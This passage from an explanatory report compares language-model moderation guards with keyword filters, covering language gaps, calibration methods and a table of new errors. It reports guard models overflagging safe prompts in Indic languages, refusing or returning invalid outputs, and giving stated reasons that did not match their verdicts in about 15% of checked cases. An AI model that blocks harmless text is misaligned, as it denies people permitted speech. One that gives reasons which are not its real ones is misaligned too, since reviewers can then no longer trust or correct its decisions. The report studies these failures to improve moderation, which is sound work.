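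The list route also lost precision in Greek, though less. Its recall hardly changed even though the English list is more than 13 times as long, probably because a few common terms account for most matches. These figures overstate how well the lists work alone, because Claude had already rejected the matches it considered harmless. In English, adding the list to the model raised recall from 76% to 89% and lowered precision by one percentage point.

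The average area under the precision–recall curve was 5 to 6 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. On general prompts, Llama Guard 4's score fell from 92.6 to 84.6, while GPT-4o's fell by only 2.6 points. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

Culture seems to matter more than language. Tasawong and colleagues had a model write requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos. Average scores were about 36 points lower on these requests than on the general prompts, even in English. Part of the drop may come from the mix of labels, because this kind of score falls when a smaller share of the texts is harmful. Telling SEA-LION, which had trained on a lot of text from the region, to consider local norms raised its score in the regional languages by 7.3 points. The same instruction lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o by 2.7 and 1.5 points.

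Rules also work poorly in languages they weren't written for, but they usually miss harmful messages rather than flag harmless ones. An English word list, for example, finds almost nothing in Tamil. HaloGuard's smaller model flagged most safe prompts in Indic languages, so it could be more disruptive for speakers of those languages than a filter that does nothing.

### Reasons that may not be the cause

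A language model can explain its verdict much more fully than a keyword filter can, but the explanation may not give the real reason. When AutoModerator wrongly removed a comment containing "entrenched", its log could show that the letters "tren" had matched. That was the real reason, and a moderator could fix the rule. *xList-Hate*, a 2026 study of hate speech detection, describes most explanations in the field as either written after the fact or focused on individual words.

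The guard ARBITER's written comparisons failed to match its verdicts in about 15% of the cases that people checked. This is a rough lower limit on the rate of misleading explanations, because an explanation can match a verdict without having caused it. In Chance and Chang's experiment with reclaimed slurs, adding definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, which also suggests that reasons and decisions can vary separately.

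In Liartis and colleagues' study, annotators scored how well each explanation conveyed why a text was hate speech. Claude's explanations averaged 4.2 out of 5 in English, 4.5 in French and 3.4 in Greek. Explanations of wrong flags often included irrelevant details, and some exaggerated how toxic the text was. These ratings measure whether an explanation is sensible and complete, not whether it identifies the real cause of the verdict. To test that, a researcher would have to change the feature the explanation mentions and check whether the verdict changes.

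Decisions made by a language model are harder to appeal because the source of an error is harder to find. Palla and colleagues point out that a bad decision may come from the wording of the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or both. With a keyword rule, the person who wrote the rule can usually find the fault in minutes.

### Measures that reduce these errors

Developers can reduce several of these errors by running the model more than once. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score emails for signs of phishing or spam, with a threshold meant to keep false positives at or below 1%. With random sampling, recall rose from 28.5% for one run to 73.2% for the average of three, while false positives stayed at about 0.5%. A single greedy run, which is a fairer baseline, had a recall of 56.4%. Averaging helped because single answers took only a few coarse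 values, and averages could fall between them. Running the model three times triples the cost, and it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Keeping the same versions of the model and prompt prevents unannounced changes. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt, along with the reason and the resulting outputs, much as programmers do with code. The benefit is hard to quantify, but such a record would at least reveal changes like the drop in GPT-3.5's recall. Reviewers should compare verdicts text by text, since average accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

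The standard treatment for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant *T*:

log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = (1/*T*) × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The best values of *T* for Hu's models ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A probability of 99% becomes 85% when *T* is 2.7 and 62% when *T* is 9.0. The adjustment never moves a probability across 50%, so it leaves every verdict unchanged. It cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

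Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Hu's. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 0.285 to 0.263, and WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.140. This is probably because Liu and colleagues chose *T* on XSTest and applied it to other data sets, whereas Hu used one half of a collection to calibrate for the other half. If so, a service should calibrate on its own messages. Training can also help. Pinneri and Louizos found that guards trained to score paraphrases alike were calibrated about as well as guards with temperature scaling, or better.

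If the main concern is false alarms, a developer can set the threshold from known harmless texts. In the method that Bista and colleagues tested, conformal calibration, each new email gets the value

(1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of harmless emails in the calibration set and *k* is how many of them scored at least as high as the new one. With 2,000 harmless emails and a target of 1%, the system flags an email only if at most 19 of them scored as high. The table compares this with a threshold chosen in the ordinary way for the same target. The researchers trained BERT for the task and prompted the other two models.

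| Model | Ordinary threshold: false positives / recall | Conformal threshold: false positives / recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

Claude's false positive rate with the ordinary threshold was four times the target, probably because Claude returned only 11 different scores, so moving the threshold by one step changes the classification of many emails at once. Conformal calibration met the target for all three models, but it left GPT-4o's recall too low for most uses. Conformal calibration guarantees the target only while new harmless emails resemble the ones in the calibration set.

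Human review helps most when a model's wrong verdicts are its least confident ones. Hu calculated that if people reviewed the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4% for Gemma, compared with 17.3% on all texts, and 4.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with 13.6%. For OLMo it would still be about 25%, down from 32%. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence. Few services could review half of their messages, and reviewers would never see the errors that a model makes with high confidence.

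### Which errors are new

The table compares language models with keyword filters and hand-written rules. "Worse" means that rules have the problem too, but to a lesser degree.

| | Error | Comparison with rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | Different verdicts from run to run | Rules always repeat their result; greedy decoding nearly does |
| New | Changes after a provider's update | A list changes only when someone edits it |
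| New | Overconfident scores | Yes-or-no rules have no scores, but word-count classifiers do |
| New | Refusals and invalid outputs | A rule either matches or doesn't |
| New | A prompt affecting the verdict on an answer | Impossible if a rule checks only the answer |
| New | A stated reason that isn't the cause | A matched rule identifies its cause |
| Worse | Unexpected effects of small policy edits | A person can often predict the effect of editing a pattern |
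| Worse, for many small guards | False alarms on unfamiliar documents | Narrow attack patterns rarely match harmless contracts |
| Shared | Disagreement between systems | Two word lists can also differ widely |
| Shared | Unequal treatment of groups and dialects | C4's word list had a large dialect gap |
| Shared | Language gaps | Lists mostly miss harm, while some guards flag too much |
| Reduced | False alarms on harmless uses of sensitive words | The best guards pass most such sentences, and a bare list flags them all |
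| Reduced | Missed harm that contains no listed phrase | Large prompted models found contract attacks that the patterns missed |
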